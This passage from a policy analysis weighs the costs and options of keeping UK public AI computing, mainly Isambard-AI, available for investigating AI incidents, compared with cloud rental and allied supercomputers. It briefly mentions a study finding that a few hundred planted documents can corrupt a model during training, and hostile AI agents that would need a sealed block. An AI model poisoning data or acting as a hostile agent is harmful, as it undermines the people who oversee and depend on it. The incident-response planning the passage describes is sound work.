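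American spy agencies are unlikely to have much computing power to lend. The Trump administration approved $9 billion for AI chips for the CIA and the National Security Agency because it feared a shortage would hold back their classified work, according to *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check*.

Job (a), running an open-weight incident model, could begin on AISI's own platform, which probably runs on ordinary x86 servers in a commercial cloud. Isambard-AI becomes more attractive when the job needs dozens of nodes, as a rerun with 1,200 agents would.

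The AIRR is best suited to job (c), reading logs with an open-weight model. Four nodes are enough, the model doesn't need tools, and no AI developer has to give permission. A victim could also apply for time without AISI's help. In one recent funding notice, UKRI aims to give access within two weeks of an application, which is quicker than the month it allows for Gateway but still too slow for an attack in progress.

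BriCS may soon make job (c) easier. It is preparing an inference service, which would run models on Isambard-AI and answer requests from many users, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. AISI could then send logs to a model that was already running, without clearing any nodes. According to the university's *UK Sovereign AI*, the start-up Doubleword already runs models on Isambard-AI at 90 to 95% lower cost than other leading providers and starts them up 70 times faster. The low cost may partly reflect the free chips, but the faster start would be useful in an emergency.

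### Renting or borrowing instead

Cloud rental is the main alternative to the AIRR for jobs (a) and (c). ExCALIBUR (2024), a British research software programme, estimated that an Amazon server with eight H100 chips cost about $100 an hour. Two such servers could hold a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight, and renting both for 30 days at that rate would cost about $144,000, or £108,000. Prices have fallen a good deal since.

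The government has started buying cloud time for the AIRR, but not for emergencies. BIST's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 projects up to £400,000 each in cloud credits, which the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, hands out. Applications were open for one week in July. Only small and medium-sized companies could apply, so a hospital trust or a large water company was ineligible. One full award would run the trillion-weight model for 111 days even at the 2024 price, so a small emergency account for AISI under the same arrangement would be cheap.

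The government might still be unable to rely on a cloud company. Customers often have to book large groups of linked chips in advance. The biggest providers are American, so the White House could restrict them as it briefly restricted Anthropic's models in June. Some also have an interest in the findings, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. BT and the cloud company Nscale are building AI data centres at three BT sites, which will provide a British alternative.

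The allied machines that best match Isambard-AI are in Europe. Germany's JUPITER and Switzerland's Alps use the same GH200 chips, so a model AISI had tested in Bristol should run on either with little extra work. In the June 2025 TOP500 list, JUPITER was nearly four times as fast as Isambard-AI, and Alps was twice as fast. Britain belongs to EuroHPC, the European partnership behind JUPITER, but its access is for research, and emergency use would need a separate agreement.

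Researchers who briefed Parliament argued that countries like Britain should pool their AI infrastructure because none is likely to reach the frontier alone (the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*). These countries could start small by promising to lend each other nodes in an emergency.

The planned American computing reserve would be another natural partner, but so far it has only a pilot office. NITRD, the American government's coordinating body for computing research, lists no activity by that office after a workshop in March 2025.

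### The price of 64 idle nodes

If the government kept 64 nodes of Isambard-AI free for emergencies, those nodes could run 16 copies of a trillion-weight model or fully fine-tune one. They contain 256 chips, or 4.7% of the machine, and would supply 256 × 8,760 = 2.24 million GPU hours over a year. By comparison, the whole *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU hours.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build and will cost roughly £75 million to run for five years, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* (2025). Spread evenly over that period, this is £60 million a year for 47.7 million GPU hours, or about £1.26 an hour. At that rate, the idle nodes would cost £2.8 million a year. The £300 million total is consistent with the OECD policy database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), which puts the government's commitment to Isambard-AI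 and Dawn at over £350 million by 2030.

The government has already spent most of that money. The nodes' share of the running costs is only about £700,000 a year, and they would use less electricity while idle, so keeping them free wouldn't add to the government's bills. The £2.8 million is a rough value for the computing that researchers would lose.

The research itself may be worth more. Salmon reported consultants' central estimate that public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1, which would put the loss at about £17 million a year. That is probably too high, because it applies an average return to the projects that would lose computing time, and UKRI would presumably turn away the weakest first.

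Investigators would need to rent chips only during emergencies. The £2.8 million would rent 256 chips for 49 days at Amazon's 2024 price, or for about 200 days at $3 per chip per hour, which some cheaper providers might charge. Renting them all year would cost about £21 million at the higher price or £5 million at the lower one. Renting would be cheaper than leaving nodes idle unless emergencies kept investigators busy on all 64 nodes for at least seven weeks a year.

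Keeping nodes idle doesn't save much time either. Even on a full machine, an urgent job at the front of the queue would typically get 64 nodes in about 70 minutes. Some nodes may be free anyway, because Olson says Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a small buffer to prevent long queues. If that figure is the share of nodes in use, up to 136 could be idle at any moment, though engineers may be repairing some of them.

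The alternative is to fill the 64 nodes with research jobs whose owners have agreed that BriCS may stop them. The National Science and Technology Council, which drew up the American plan, compared its reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of civilian aircraft that airlines use for their normal business unless the American military calls on them in a crisis.

If emergencies and drills took up 256 chips for two weeks a year, researchers would lose about 86,000 GPU hours, worth £108,000. Stopping their jobs would also destroy some unfinished work. If the jobs saved their progress every hour, each interruption would lose an average of half an hour per chip, or 128 GPU hours in total, worth about £160.

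There would be plenty of demand for interruptible time. In three months of 2026, start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would take about 17 months to supply that, even if the whole machine were used. UKRI could offer interruptible time to applicants who narrowly missed an ordinary award.

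Staff would cost more than the interruptions. The American plan allowed $2 million a year for an office and another $2 million for software to share work among many organisations' machines. Britain would need much less for one main machine. Three engineers could keep the models tested, join an on-call rota and run an annual exercise for perhaps £350,000 a year. On that guess, an interruptible reserve would cost about £460,000 a year, compared with nearly £3.2 million for keeping nodes idle and employing the same engineers.

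### What the next machines would change

The government has promised to expand the AIRR twentyfold, from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. A reserve as powerful as today's 64 nodes would then take up about 0.24% of it. Models will grow too, and in its 2025 roadmap the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected demand for computing at the frontier of AI to rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. On that forecast, the AIRR would fall even further behind what is needed to train frontier models, but it should still have room to run a few copies of most models.

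A large part of the expansion is a £750 million machine that the prime minister announced in June 2026. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invited organisations to host it. The first phase should open in early 2028 and draw up to 10 megawatts. The full machine should follow in the 2029–30 financial year and draw 20 to 30 megawatts. Much of the hardware will be specialised for inference, and the department wants it to support AI agents, so it should suit reading logs and rerunning incidents with many agents. Some of the chips will be new designs, though, so a closed model's software might be harder to move there than to Isambard-AI.

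Bristol would be an obvious candidate to host it. The university wants to build a larger supercomputer in the field opposite Isambard-AI, where it has secured access to ten times as much power, as Olson reported. That could mean almost 50 megawatts, well above the department's requirement, but the university still needs the money to build the machine.

Edinburgh's new national supercomputer is outside the AIRR, has a budget of up to £750 million, and will serve scientific modelling as well as AI. EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh centre that will run it, launched the procurement in July and expects to announce the winner in early 2027. Service should begin in the first quarter of 2028, about a year later than the government planned in 2025. The machine will have 24 megawatts of power available, about five times what Isambard-AI uses.

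In an emergency, Edinburgh would be most valuable as a second large site. If intruders forced Bristol to close, as they did ARCHER in 2020, AISI could move its work there. But until Edinburgh's new machine arrives, Isambard-AI may come under more pressure. UKRI closed ARCHER2, the previous national supercomputer, in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement would be ready, and EPCC's director called the gap inexplicable. ARCHER2 had hardly any GPUs, so it would have been little use for running a large model, but some of its users may now look for time elsewhere.

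The department's published requirements for the £750 million AIRR machine don't mention emergency use, classified work or a section that engineers could seal off. For ordinary security, a host must have ISO 27001 and the more basic Cyber Essentials Plus certificates, or a credible plan to get them by December 2028, when the first phase could have been running for most of a year. The department will also consider whether hosts can meet a stricter version of the government's Cyber Assessment Framework, which includes planning for incidents, but "incidents" here seems to mean attacks on the supercomputer itself.

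Emergency use appears only in the rules for allocating computing time, namely the roadmap's crisis principle and the clause that lets UKRI and BIST pause projects. DSIT planned to keep control of the access policy for the new machine, so the government could add an emergency rule later, but changing the building later would be harder. A row of cabinets with its own storage, log server and power switch would cost far less if the government asked for it before choosing a host.

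### Whether a standing reserve is worth having

Nobody in government seems to have argued publicly for or against reserving part of the AIRR for AI incidents. But people have made several of the relevant arguments about public computing in general.

One argument for a government machine is control. McIntosh-Smith, who directs BriCS, argues in the University of Bristol's account that Britain needs its own AI computing because foreign suppliers have switched off access to major commercial models without warning. The 2025 roadmap likewise called for capacity in the UK, "not just capacity rented from abroad". This is a good reason to have a government machine ready for jobs (a) and (c), but it does little for job (b), where the obstacle is the model weights. Control is also limited in Bristol, because the chips are American and the best open-weight models that investigators could run on them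 are mostly Chinese.

Supporters could also point out that the machine already exists. The National Science and Technology Council attributed the speed of the American COVID-19 computing effort largely to existing investments and a shared sense of urgency, but it also found that the effort had delayed other research and increased the staff's workload. In Bristol, a May 2026 survey found that 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they couldn't otherwise have done. Leaving 64 nodes idle all year would serve these users poorly. Stopping jobs on those nodes for two weeks would be much easier to defend, especially if the users running the jobs had agreed to it.

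Trained staff are another advantage, but a limited one. AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a study, run on Isambard-AI, which found that a few hundred planted documents could corrupt a model during training, so some AISI researchers evidently know the machine. But BriCS has only about 35 people. Without new engineers, an emergency service would depend on the goodwill of a small team that already supports thousands of users.

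The American plan found that the COVID-19 arrangement, which supported only open, publishable research, was inadequate for many sensitive uses, including cybersecurity. In Bristol, the same objection applies mainly to closed models and hostile agents, which would need a sealed block, and much less to reading logs.

Incidents that need 64 nodes may well be rare. That is a strong argument against idle hardware but a weaker one against three engineers and a signed agreement, because the engineers could spend most of their time on AISI's ordinary research. They would also need regular practice, and the American planners recommended at least one exercise a year.

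The strongest argument against the reserve is that renting a few cloud servers would probably be simpler, at least for a single trillion-weight model. The servers have ordinary processors, the monthly bill is small, and no researcher has to stop work. But HPE, which built Isambard-AI, warned the American planners that a crisis might also disrupt the computers they were relying on. If attackers shut down a major cloud company, British investigators would need somewhere else to read its logs. AISI could prepare by keeping the same tested open-weight model in Bristol and in a cloud account. Testing it for an hour a month in each place would cost about £20 a month for the chips in Bristol and £150 in the cloud, even at Amazon's 2024 price.
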